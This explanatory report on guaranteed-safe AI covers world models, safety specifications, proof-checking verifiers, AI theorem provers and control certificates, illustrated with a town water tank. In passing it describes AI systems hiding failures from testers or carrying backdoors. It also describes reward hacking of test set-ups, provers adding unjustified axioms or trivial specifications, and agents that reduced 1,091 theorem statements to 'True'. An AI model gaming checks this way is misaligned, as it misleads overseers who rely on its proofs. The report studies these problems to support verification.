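# How unevenly AI progress speeds up guaranteed-safe AI: verifiers, safety specifications and world models

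## What a guaranteed-safe system consists of

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of research proposals in which an AI system may run only with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee gives the probability of a stated kind of failure under stated conditions, with an argument for that figure that others can check. Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper with seventeen authors, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. Several of the authors already had their own research agendas. Ben Goldhaber, a co-author, recalled in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast about the paper, that they realised how far these agendas had converged when they met at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

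Guaranteed-safe AI takes its goal from civil engineering. Nora Ammann, another co-author, told the same podcast that in the 1870s about a quarter of bridges collapsed within ten years. Engineers today can state that a bridge has less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing within ten years, provided nobody loads it beyond a given weight. Guaranteed-safe AI aims for similar statements about AI systems, including the conditions under which they hold. Goldhaber gave the example of an AI system that draws up plans for a power grid, with a calibrated estimate, such as one in a million, of the chance that a plan takes the grid outside its tolerances.

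Ammann argues that testing alone cannot supply such a figure, because nobody tests exhaustively and the untested cases are the worrying ones. An AI system may have a backdoor or actively hide its failures from testers. A powerful system also changes the world it acts in, so it eventually meets situations unlike anything in the test set. Her alternative is to reason from an explicit model of the world, which she described as one way of getting beyond testing, and possibly not the only one.

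### The parts

A guaranteed-safe system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. Ammann treats it as separate from the AI system. It needs to be separate because people write the specification in its terms and run the verification against it. She warned against confusing it with the picture of the world a neural network forms during training, which is what "world model" often means in everyday talk about AI.

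The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that shows, by proof or by a sound bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. An outsider must be able to audit the verifier's output.

Dalrymple and colleagues define an AI system as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce together. They allow a single world model or, when nobody knows which is right, a set of them or a probability distribution over many. The same options apply to specifications.

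### A water tank

A town's water tank is a small enough example to work through by hand. A controller reads the level once an hour. If the reading is below 40 cubic metres (m³), the pump adds 20 m³ over the next hour. Otherwise the pump stays off.

The world model contains one uncertain quantity, the town's demand, which lies somewhere between 5 and 15 m³ in any hour. So the next reading is

- level + 20 − demand, if the level is below 40;
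- level − demand, otherwise.

Under the safety specification, the tank must never hold less than 10 m³ at the hourly reading.

This world model assigns no probabilities to demand. Computer scientists call such a model nondeterministic. It lists everything that might happen, and a proof has to cover every case, including a town that draws the full 15 m³ every hour for a year.

A proof is a chain of steps from assumptions to a conclusion, with each step justified by a fixed rule. A tank runs indefinitely, so a proof cannot check every hour separately. The usual solution is an invariant, a property that, once true of a system, stays true at every later step. For the tank, the invariant is that the level lies between 25 and 55 m³. Checking it takes two cases.

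- Suppose the level is at least 25 and below 40. The pump adds 20 and the town takes between 5 and 15, so the tank gains between 5 and 15. The next reading is at least 30 and below 55.
- Suppose the level is between 40 and 55. The pump is off and the tank loses between 5 and 15. The next reading is at least 25 and at most 50.

In both cases the level is back in the range. A tank that starts at, say, 40 m³ is therefore in the range at the end of every hour, as long as the pump follows its rule and the town draws only what the model allows. Since 25 is more than 10, the specification holds. A ten-year simulation would sample 87,600 hours, while the two cases above cover every hour, for every pattern of demand in the model.

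People can check that argument without a machine, but proofs about real software can run to many thousands of lines, and people lose track of them. So they write them in a proof assistant, software such as Lean in which a proof is a piece of code. A small trusted program inside the proof assistant, the kernel, checks each proof and accepts or rejects it. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of code can do it. If the kernel accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether a professor or an untrusted AI system wrote it. AI has also learned to prove things so quickly in large part because the kernel checks every attempt instantly.

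### Putting an AI system in charge of the pump

So far the system under scrutiny has been a fixed rule. Suppose the town now hands the pump to an AI system that plans around electricity prices and may choose any amount from 0 to 20 m³ each hour. The engineers don't have to prove anything about its inner workings. They can place a gatekeeper between it and the pump, a system that lets an action through only after verifying it against the world model and the specification. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, describes the gatekeeper as an intermediary between human users and a potentially dangerous system that lets only provably safe actions through. (The same entry puts the number of people working full-time on guaranteed-safe AI at somewhere between 10 and 100, so this is a small field.)

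For the tank, the gatekeeper's check is one line of arithmetic. Call the level *x* and the proposed pumping *u*. The next reading must stay between 25 and 55 whatever the town does, so *x* + *u* − 15 must be at least 25 and *x* + *u* − 5 at most 55. Together these come to

40 ≤ *x* + *u* ≤ 60.

At 30 m³, a proposal to pump 12 m³ passes the check. At 38 m³, a proposal to leave the pump off until power gets cheaper at midnight fails, and the old rule takes over for that hour. The old rule always passes, since it gives a sum between 45 and 60 when the tank is below 40 m³ and between 40 and 55 otherwise, so there is always a safe action to fall back on. The tank therefore stays in its range even if the AI system is confused or hostile.

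The refusal at 38 m³ was overcautious. With the pump off, the tank would have fallen to 23 m³ at worst, well above 10, and the pump could have refilled it from there. The range from 10 to 55 is also an invariant, and a gatekeeper using it instead of the narrower range would have let the AI wait. Finding a good invariant is part of the verification work, and it determines how much use people get out of the AI.

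### When the world model is wrong

One evening a warehouse catches fire and the fire brigade connects to the mains. Total demand in that hour is 45 m³. The tank starts the hour with 25 m³ and the pump adds 20 m³, so the tank is empty at the end of the hour.

The proof is still correct, and a kernel would still accept it during the warehouse fire. But the theorem applies only if hourly demand is between 5 and 15 m³, and demand was outside that range that evening. In the definition, "relative to the world model" means that the guarantee covers the world the model describes, and it carries over to the town only as far as the town resembles the model.

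The failure can also follow an odd pattern, because the engineers didn't design the pump rule with fires in mind. A tank at 40 m³ would have run dry because its pump was off, while one at 39 m³ would have had 14 m³ left because its pump was running.

Repairing the guarantee takes more work on the model than on the pump rule. Widening the model's range of demand to 5–45 m³ is not enough, because the model would then allow a fire every hour, and no pump rule could meet the specification when the pump adds only 20 m³ an hour. The model also has to limit how long fires last and how often they occur. Suppose it allows one hour of fire followed by at least six ordinary hours. The guarantee then holds if the pump switches on below 55 m³ instead of 40 m³ and the tank holds at least 70 m³. In ordinary hours the level stays between 40 and 70 m³. A fire hour leaves at least 10 m³, and six ordinary hours,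 each adding at least 5 m³, bring the level back to 40 m³ before the next fire can start.

The new proof is another few lines of arithmetic. But somebody also has to establish that fires in this town last an hour and are followed by six hours without another. That means going through the fire service's records, finding out how much water the hydrants can draw, and deciding whether a fire that starts next door two hours later counts as the same fire. The proof checker's kernel will not catch mistakes in this work.

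### Putting a number on the model's errors

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how a guarantee weakens as the model's errors accumulate. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the guarantee over *n* steps holds with probability at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

The guarantee holds through each step with probability at least 1 − ε, and these probabilities multiply. This requires ε to bound the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. An average error rate over the whole period isn't enough. For the tank, a step is an hour, so a year has 8,760 steps.

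| Chance per hour that the model is wrong (ε) | Roughly one wrong hour in | Guarantee holds for a full year with probability at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 weeks | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 months | 42% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11 years | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 years | 99.1% |

Even a model that errs for only one hour in six weeks makes the yearly guarantee worthless. These figures are lower bounds on the probability of safety. A demand of 16 m³ counts as a model error even though it would not harm the tank, so the true chance of trouble may be much lower than the formula allows for. But the guarantee establishes only the lower bound. Claiming more requires showing which errors are harmless, which means including them in the model.

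It is also hard to establish that ε is small. Suppose the waterworks has twenty years of hourly records, about 175,000 hours, and demand stayed within 5–15 m³ in every one. If the hours are independent, we can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is below about 1 in 58,000. With that bound, the formula gives an 86% guarantee for the coming year. The standard that Ammann quoted for bridges, one chance in a million over ten years, would need an ε of about 1 in 88 billion, and nobody has records that long. Establishing an ε that small requires knowing *why* demand cannot leave the range. For example, the outlet pipe could be too narrow to pass more than 15 m³ an hour, though it might then supply too little water for firefighting.

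The formula accounts only for errors in the world model, not for a specification that leaves out something people care about. The tank's specification, for example, has no upper limit, so a controller that flooded the street every night would satisfy it.

### The ladders, and which rungs count as a guarantee

The research agendas in the family build their parts to very different standards, so Dalrymple and colleagues give each part a scale that starts at 0 and rises roughly with the safety a successful version would bring.

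World models are ranked from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 0 has no explicit model, and the designers' assumptions about the world are only implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can interpret. At Level 2, a machine learns a distribution over explicit causal models, and people can test whether it gives enough weight to models they already have reason to believe. Level 3 consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the fundamental laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model and instead requires the guarantee to hold in every possible world. The tank's model is somewhere near Level 3 once a water engineer has checked it line by line. The audit could still miss something, since the engineer might also have forgotten about fires.

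Safety specifications range from none at all, at the lowest level, to Level 7, which covers everything people might want in every situation. Nobody knows how to write a Level 7 specification, and a system as simple as a water tank doesn't need one. The levels in between differ mainly in how fully the acceptable effects are spelled out in a form people can inspect, rather than left to a trained model to judge.

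The ladder for verifiers is the longest and goes up to Level 10. It starts with no quantitative guarantee, moves through increasingly thorough testing and then estimates of probability, and ends with sound bounds and formal proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* explicitly requires a verifier at Level 8, 9 or 10 for a guaranteed-safe system. ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, sets a slightly lower minimum for the programme it built on these ideas. Its *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) covers Levels 7 to 9, so it also accepts estimates that are certain to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, provided they use adversarial training.

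*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sets no such minimum for the world model or the specification. A system must have both to meet the definition, but either may be at a fairly low level. The paper counts Bengio's own agenda as guaranteed safe, for example, and places its world model at Level 2. Two systems can therefore both be guaranteed safe, with equally strict proofs, when experts have read every line of one world model and a machine learned the other. This is defensible, because there is an agreed test for whether a proof is correct and nothing comparable for whether a model of a town is true. But it means that the word "guaranteed" covers the link between the parts and tells a buyer little about the quality of the world model or the specification. Anyone deciding whether to rely on such a system should ask what level its world model is before asking about the proof.

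### Where the time goes if proof is cheap

The strictest requirement therefore falls on the verifier, where AI has improved most. AI systems have become much better at writing proofs and code, and for the tank they could do nearly all of the verifier's work: finding the invariant, widening it so that the gatekeeper refuses less, and proving everything again after the threshold moves from 40 to 55. The remaining work is in the specification and the world model. The specification depends on the choice of 10 m³ as the danger mark and still lacks a rule about flooding, and the world model depends on the facts about fires.

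People who have argued about the proposal mostly expect the answer to be the world model. In the forum discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one sceptic thought that hand-building a model able to keep up with a highly capable AI would very likely be unworkable "even with vast amounts of AI labor", but was less sure that the same held for checking proofs. A defender replied that the model only has to predict the variables that matter to the specification. The tank example partly supports both views. Its specification mentions only the water level, so the model could leave out almost everything about the town, but one of the things it left out emptied the tank.

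There is much less evidence on how much AI speeds up work on specifications and world models than on how much it speeds up proof. AI appears to help most with the verifier, less with the safety specification and least with the world model, especially models of people and institutions. The rest of the report covers the parts in that order.

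## Proving that a program meets its specification

The tank's gatekeeper is only one line of arithmetic, but a programmer can still implement it incorrectly. Suppose the program stores each number in a single byte, which holds whole numbers from 0 to 255 and wraps round to 0 after that. If the tank holds 50 m³ and the AI system proposes to pump in 250 m³, the sum is 300, which wraps round to 44. The gatekeeper approves the action because 44 lies between 40 and 60.

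Program verification means proving that a program meets its specification on every possible input, including ones that testers might never try, such as a request for 250 from a pump that can't deliver more than 20.

### From a statement to an accepted proof

Suppose the town also limits each day's pumping, so the gatekeeper needs the total of 24 hourly amounts, each a whole number from 0 to 20. The program starts at zero and adds the amounts one by one. It still stores the total in a single byte, but it is written in a language that stops with an error when a number gets too big. A proof that the program is correct might go like this.

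1. The engineer states the theorem: for every list of 24 whole numbers from 0 to 20, the program finishes without an error and returns their sum.
2. The prover, human or AI, proposes an invariant: after *i* hours, the running total equals the sum of the first *i* amounts.
3. The proof assistant rejects the attempt. An addition could push the total past 255, and the invariant doesn't rule that out.
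4. The prover strengthens the invariant by adding that the total is at most 20 × *i*. This takes a lemma, a small theorem for use inside a larger one: adding at most 20 to a total of at most 20 × *i* gives at most 20 × (*i* + 1).
5. The proof assistant accepts the lemma but still rejects the proof, because after 13 hours the bound is 260.

The theorem cannot be proved because it is false. Pumping 20 m³ an hour for thirteen hours crashes the program. The engineer instead stores the total in a two-byte number, which goes up to 65,535. The invariant now holds to the end of the day, when the total is at most 480, and the kernel accepts the proof. The faulty program would have passed any test in which the day's pumping came to 255 m³ or less.

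Most of the skill lies in choosing the invariants and lemmas, and AI systems find them by the same cycle of proposal, rejection and repair. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, used about the simplest version. They gave a language model a formal specification, ran its answer through the checker and sent back the error messages, for up to five rounds on most tasks. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, describe a much more elaborate system called EasyProver. An AI agent splits a goal into lemmas and hands them to other agents, each with its own working memory. These agents may spend dozens of steps on a lemma but return only the finished proof, so their failed attempts don't take up space in the first agent's memory. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents.

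### Why proof suits trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, strengthening whatever earned a reward. Something has to score the model's attempts, and for most kinds of work this is the bottleneck. When training models on ordinary code, developers usually score it with tests. But tests cover a limited number of cases, and Ganguly and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for passing them can learn to exploit the test set-up instead of writing code that works, a problem known as reward hacking.

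A kernel's verdict covers every case, and it comes fast. In EasyProver's set-up, Lean takes about 0.2 seconds to process a piece of proof once its libraries are in memory. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof one of the best applications of language models, because the checker rejects whatever they hallucinate. David Dalrymple, who directs ARIA's programme, argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that reward hacking is much harder against a trusted kernel than against tests. (Harder, but not impossible, since kernels have bugs too.)

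*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained this way at scale. Its core is a neural network with 3 billion parameters that reads an unfinished Lean proof, suggests the next commands and estimates how many more the proof will need. A search program tries the promising commands, looks at what remains to be proved after each, and continues from there.

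The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from proofs that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The next stage, reinforcement learning, needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so the team used a language model to translate about a million ordinary maths problems into Lean, many of them in several versions. This kind of translation, called autoformalisation, produced around 80 million formal statements.

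For each attempt, the system randomly chose whether to try to prove or disprove the statement. Each command subtracted one point, so a 12-command proof scored −12 and a shorter one scored higher. If a proof split into separate parts, the longest part determined the score, which rewarded the network for splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty. The network then trained on the attempts that Lean had accepted, which improved its suggestions on the next problem. The whole phase took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

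Bad translations didn't harm training, because a Lean statement that misrepresents the original maths problem can still be proved or disproved, and so still gives the network practice. A developer can therefore train a prover on millions of machine-written statements that no human has read. The same approach doesn't work for the specification of a real system, where mistranslation is the error people are worried about.

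AlphaProof proved 28% of a held-out set of problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, using one chip for two minutes per problem. With about 500 chip-days per problem, mostly used for further training on variants of that problem, it proved 56%. The best earlier system had proved 5%. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, taking two to three days on each, after experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. It proved only about a fifth of past Olympiad problems in combinatorics.

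Hubert and colleagues thought AlphaProof's training was probably beyond the reach of most academic groups. Two years after that Olympiad, EasyProver proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, the collection from which AlphaProof's test problems came. EasyProver uses Fable 5, a general-purpose Anthropic model, with no additional training. Ganguly and colleagues can't rule out that Fable 5 saw informal solutions to some of these problems in training, though it still had to write proofs that Lean would accept.

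### How far the scores have moved

Competition mathematics is very different from software, so researchers have built separate benchmarks for programs. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Sun and colleagues, 2024) takes 782 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and removes the hints, mostly invariants and assertions, that let the verifier confirm them. A model must then supply hints that work. Claude 3 Opus, the best model in June 2024, succeeded on 68% of the programs. When Bursuc and colleagues repeated the test in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 89%, and about 96% of the programs were solved by at least one of their models. In *AxDafny* (2026), a system built around Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 92.7% on its own.

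In the AxDafny experiments, GPT-5.5 verified 55% of the programs with a single attempt. With the repair cycle, in which it could read the verifier's messages and try again up to 15 times, it verified 89%.

Filling in hints is the easy version of the task, because the program and its specification already exist. Bursuc and colleagues tested the harder version, which they call vericoding, in which the model gets only a formal specification and has to write both the program and the proof. They collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and tried nine models on them. Verus, in the table below, is a tool for verifying Rust programs.

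| Language | Specifications collected | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The percentages cover only tasks that passed quality checks and exclude about 4,000 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, which the team scored separately.

The gap between languages remains when the tasks are the same. Of the 172 tasks that exist in all three languages, at least one model solved 96% in Dafny, 78% in Verus and 44% in Lean. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) found the same order on identical classical algorithms, with scores of about 40% in Dafny, at most 25% in Verus and around 10% in Lean.

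In Dafny and Verus, the programmer supplies the invariants and an automated solver tries to fill in the small steps between them. In Lean, somebody has to direct the argument step by step. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because Dafny's whole numbers have no upper limit, while a Verus proof has to rule out overflows in Rust's fixed-size numbers, like the one in the pumping total. Verus is also newer, so models have seen fewer examples of it. For Lean, Bursuc and colleagues mostly blame the training data, which contained plenty of mathematics and little program verification. Their set-up also put the models at a disadvantage, because they saw the state of the proof five times per task, while a person writing Lean sees it change with every line.

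Dafny is convenient, but its users have to trust its solver, which is a far larger program than Lean's kernel. That is a drawback in a guaranteed-safe system, where outsiders have to be able to audit the verifier's output. So it matters a good deal whether AI can become as good at writing proofs in Lean as it is in Dafny.

On existing benchmarks, AI has become much better at proving that programs meet their specifications. As late as May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 scored only 24.6% on 423 of the Lean vericoding tasks, and that the leading American models had gained between 0.7 and 4 percentage points on their predecessors. But those runs had the models' reasoning mode switched off. Ganguly and colleagues let the models in their system, EasyProver, reason, use tools and delegate. EasyProver resolved all 189 tasks in VERINA,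 a set of Lean tasks about programs on which the best score was initially 4.9% in 2025. It also resolved 99.5% of the 600 tasks in NTP4VC, which are logical claims that verification tools generate from industrial code. Specialised provers had proved at most 3% of these.

"Resolved" here means proved or disproved, because some benchmark statements are false. An earlier system from the company Harmonic proved 160 of VERINA's tasks and disproved another 23. EasyProver did worse on CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, resolving 113 of the 143 tasks it could attempt.

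Scores near 100% reflect the easiness of the benchmarks more than the state of verification. Ganguly and colleagues built a harder test. One AI agent wrote Rust solutions to competitive programming problems, a tool translated them into Lean with every possible overflow and crash made explicit, and another agent wrote specifications. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements. It did best on edge cases, such as empty inputs (84%), and worst on explicit contracts (31%), which set out what a program needs from its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. The programs were short, and contracts are the kind of specification a gatekeeper would need.

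### Software that AI proved in 2026

The largest case is CompCert, a compiler that translates C source code into instructions for a processor. It comes with a machine-checked proof that the instructions behave as the source code allows. Developing its first version in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) took about three person-years. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) moved CompCert's verified core to Lean in about six weeks. The result has 391,963 lines of Lean, and AI agents running OpenAI's models completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list.

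One expert directed the agents and sent them 1,071 messages. Almost nine in ten were about workflow and coordination, and only three gave technical direction. The agents, working unattended, cut the list to 471 proofs. The expert then ran guided sessions file by file, deciding what to attempt next and when to start afresh, while the agents still found the proofs. Recorded usage was 83.5 billion tokens, mostly source code and context that the agents read repeatedly. About 59% of the tokens went to reviewing and repairing the translated definitions and theorem statements before most of the proving began.

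It was a translation, though. CompCert's developers had already worked out the structure of the proof and its main invariants, so six weeks is not an estimate of how long AI would take to verify a new compiler. In a follow-up experiment closer to new work, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve the Lean compiler while keeping the correctness theorem proved. It added optimisations such as instruction scheduling, and the compiled programs ran 11.7% faster than those from the original CompCert. After the same amount of time on the Rocq version, the speedup was 2.3%. Each figure comes from a single run and includes differences that existed before the agent started, so the gap between Lean and Rocq may not be stable.

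An existing program can also serve as the specification for its replacement. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), AI agents write a faster version of a program and a proof that it is equivalent to the original. Nobody has to state mathematically what the program should do, but the new version keeps any mistakes in the original.

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to verify many libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), Claude turned existing fuzz tests, which run a program on generated inputs, into formal specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries won't crash under stated conditions, and Rocq checked the proofs. Claude also found hundreds of bugs, fixed them and proved the repaired code. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of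 input and more than 2 GB of memory, a combination a tester is unlikely to try by chance. Not crashing is a much weaker property than the one proved for CompCert, but people can state it for almost any library without knowing what the library does.

Companies are also beginning to use such proofs on their own products. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how proofs about critical parts of the company's Monad blockchain revealed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

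### How a bad proof shows itself

A proof protects people only if a kernel has checked it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Wang and colleagues note that many of them, but not all, have formal proofs that a machine can check. The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that OpenAI warned the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

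Software can search a formal proof for signs of most of its possible faults. The simplest fault is a placeholder, such as "sorry" in Lean, which lets people leave part of a proof missing while they work on the rest. In Dafny and Verus, a programmer can assume something false, from which anything can be proved. Bursuc and colleagues used a script to look for these faults, and for models that replaced the specification with one that is trivially true. They also expected models to open a comment in one block of code and close it in another, commenting out the specification in between, but none did.

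Extra axioms are harder to spot by eye. An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, and a prover who is stuck can add a fourth that assumes the missing step. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used in its lemmas. Some extra axioms are legitimate. For example, Lean can run a long calculation as compiled code instead of checking each step, and it records this as an axiom because the proof then relies on the compiler as well as the kernel.

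The rules for which proofs count can change a score noticeably. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), an AI system passed all 100 sampled tasks from VeriSoftBench, a benchmark of proofs about software, under the benchmark's own rules. It passed 88 when proofs that used disallowed axioms were not counted. Independent checkers accepted 63 of the 69 candidate proofs they judged. EasyProver avoids the problem by freezing the theorem statement before the search begins and checking every finished proof with a separate program, which rejects placeholders and any axiom that isn't on a fixed list.

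The kernel can also have bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, an item on a news aggregator, mentions a bug in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Such bugs matter more when AI writes the proofs, because training that rewards every accepted proof will also reward proofs that pass only because of a kernel bug.

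The usual defence is to check the proof again with kernels that other people wrote, since a false proof would then have to get past all of them. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities checked it within about a day. They used several independent checkers, two of which have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. They also worked from an inert export of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

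Even a correct proof about a program covers only part of what happens when the program runs. CompCert4Lean's theorem doesn't cover the software that reads the C source or the software that assembles the final machine code. Running the compiler also means trusting Lean's own compiler. Wang and colleagues used tests to check what the proof leaves out, including a comparison with the original CompCert on more than 18,000 programs, in which the intermediate code matched every time. Anthropic's proofs are about the compiled machine code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them.

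All of these checks accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. In the CompCert port, the first audit found 1,091 theorem statements that the agents had reduced to "True", and the code containing them had built without errors.

### What is still hard

Bursuc and colleagues' vericoding tasks typically have solutions of under 100 lines, and the models failed more often as their solutions got longer. In *Vero* (2026), AI systems had to produce both the code and the proofs for 43 software repositories. The best system completed 27, and 10 were not completed by any system. *Vero* attributes the gap to repository-scale organisation rather than skill at individual proofs.

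Recent work in mathematics suggests that AI can make rapid progress on this kind of problem. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with only occasional high-level guidance from people. Mereja reports that an earlier attempt stalled when the agents lost track of the state of the project. A shared map of which theorems depend on which solved this problem.

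Mathematicians can state Fermat's Last Theorem in one line and agree on what it means. In *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article about start-ups that hope to verify the world's software, Metz explains that training AI on code is significantly harder than on mathematics. Software is messier, and somebody has to write a formal specification of what an application should do before an AI system can prove anything about it.

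Concurrency, where several programs run at once and share memory, is the other large gap. Suppose the town buys a second pump with its own AI system and its own copy of the gatekeeper. The tank is at 35 m³, and both AI systems ask to pump in 15 m³. Each gatekeeper reads the level, adds 15, gets 50 and approves, because 50 is below the tank's limit of 55. Together the pumps add 30, which brings the sum to 65, so the tank may end the hour above its limit even though each gatekeeper is provably correct on its own.

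A system that controls physical equipment usually has to do several things at once. When two programs run at the same time, a proof has to cover every order in which their steps might interleave, and two programs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Logicians have methods for reasoning about all these orders together, but AI has had little practice with them. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) notes that the benchmarks for Rocq consist almost entirely of programs that run alone, and omit concurrency and detailed reasoning about shared memory. *Vero* has no concurrent protocols either, because they don't translate easily into Lean, and Anthropic's 239 proofs all concern single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time.

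## Proving that a controller keeps a physical system safe

A proof about the gatekeeper's code shows that the program adds and compares correctly. It doesn't cover the water. To guarantee that the tank stays above 10 m³, a verifier also has to reason about how the level responds to the pump, and a real tank doesn't change in hourly jumps. Its level moves continuously:

rate of change of *x* = *u* − *w*

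Here *x* is the level in m³, *u* is the pumping and *w* is the town's demand, both in m³ per hour. This is a differential equation. It gives the level's rate of change at every moment, and the level's path over time follows from that.

The state of the tank is one number, so it has one dimension. The state of a drone flying in a vertical plane has six: two for its position, one for its tilt, and three for how fast each of these is changing. A proof has to cover every path from every permitted starting state, and for most equations of motion nobody can write the paths as a formula.

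Engineers therefore look for a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence shows that a property holds. Ideally, a certificate is easy to check even if it is hard to find. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) points out that the main attraction of certificates is that they work directly on the equations, without anyone having to solve them first.

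### Certificates for motion

A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles down. It assigns each state a number *V*, rather like height in a bowl. *V* is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and must satisfy

rate of change of *V* < 0 at every state except the target.

Suppose the town draws a steady 10 m³ an hour and the pump follows the rule *u* = 10 + 0.5 × (40 − *x*), which aims for 40 m³ and is within the pump's range for levels from 20 to 60. The level then changes at −0.5 × (*x* − 40) per hour. Take *V* = (*x* − 40)². By the chain rule, *V* changes at

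2(*x* − 40) × (−0.5)(*x* − 40) = −(*x* − 40)² = −*V*.

So *V* always falls. A tank at 50 m³ has a *V* of 100. An hour later, *V* is about 37 and the level is about 46 m³.

Real demand varies, and then the level can't settle at exactly 40. Capucci and Myers use a version of the inequality for systems with outside inputs, in which *V* must fall unless the disturbance is large enough to push it up. If *a* is the amount by which demand differs from 10, the tank satisfies

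rate of change of *V* ≤ −½*V* + 2*a*².

The proof is one line, because the right side minus the left is ½(*x* − 40 + 2*a*)², which is never negative. With demand between 5 and 15, 2*a*² is at most 50, so *V* falls whenever it is above 100. A tank that starts between 30 and 50 m³ stays in that range, and one that starts a little outside drifts back.

A barrier function shows that a system never enters a forbidden region, whether or not it settles. It is a function *h* that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge, with

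rate of change of *h* ≥ −*c* × *h*

for some constant *c*. The closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses. For the tank, let *h* = *x* − 10 and *c* = 0.5. In the worst case demand is 15, and the inequality becomes *u* ≥ 20 − 0.5*x*. At 40 m³ the pump may be off, at 30 it must supply at least 5 m³ an hour, and at 10 it must supply 15, which is within its limit of 20.

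This gives the town a gatekeeper that works at every moment instead of once an hour. The gatekeeper interferes less when *c* is larger. With *c* = 2, the pump may stay off until the level drops to 17.5 m³. But the inequality assumes the pump responds instantly, and at that level a half-hour delay would use up the whole margin.

### Certificates for chance

Both of these certificates cover the worst case. If the model gives probabilities for demand, a verifier can instead bound the chance of failure. One certificate for this is a reach-avoid supermartingale. It shows that a system reaches a target without entering an unsafe state on the way, with probability at least *p*. It is a function *V* that is never negative and meets three conditions:

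- *V* is at most 1 at the start.
- *V* is at least 1/(1 − *p*) in every unsafe state.
- In every other state short of the target, the expected value of *V* after the next step is lower than its present value by at least some fixed amount.

Suppose the tank holds 25 m³ after maintenance, and the operators want it to reach 40 m³ without falling to 10 m³. Each hour, the pump adds 10 m³ and the town draws 5 m³ with probability 0.8 or 15 m³ with probability 0.2, so the level rises or falls by 5 m³.

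Let *V* be 1 at 25 m³, double with each 5 m³ lost and halve with each 5 m³ gained. The expected value of *V* after an hour is 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 times its current value, so it falls as required. At 10 m³, *V* is 8. Since the average of *V* never rises above its starting value of 1, the chance of ever reaching 8 is at most one in eight, so the tank refills safely with probability at least 87.5%.

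A certificate in which *V* triples with each 5 m³ lost gives a stronger guarantee. The expected value of *V* still falls, to 0.87 times its present value, and *V* is 27 at the danger mark, so the guarantee rises to 96.3%. The true probability of staying safe is 98.5%, higher than either certificate guarantees.

### Training a network to find the certificate

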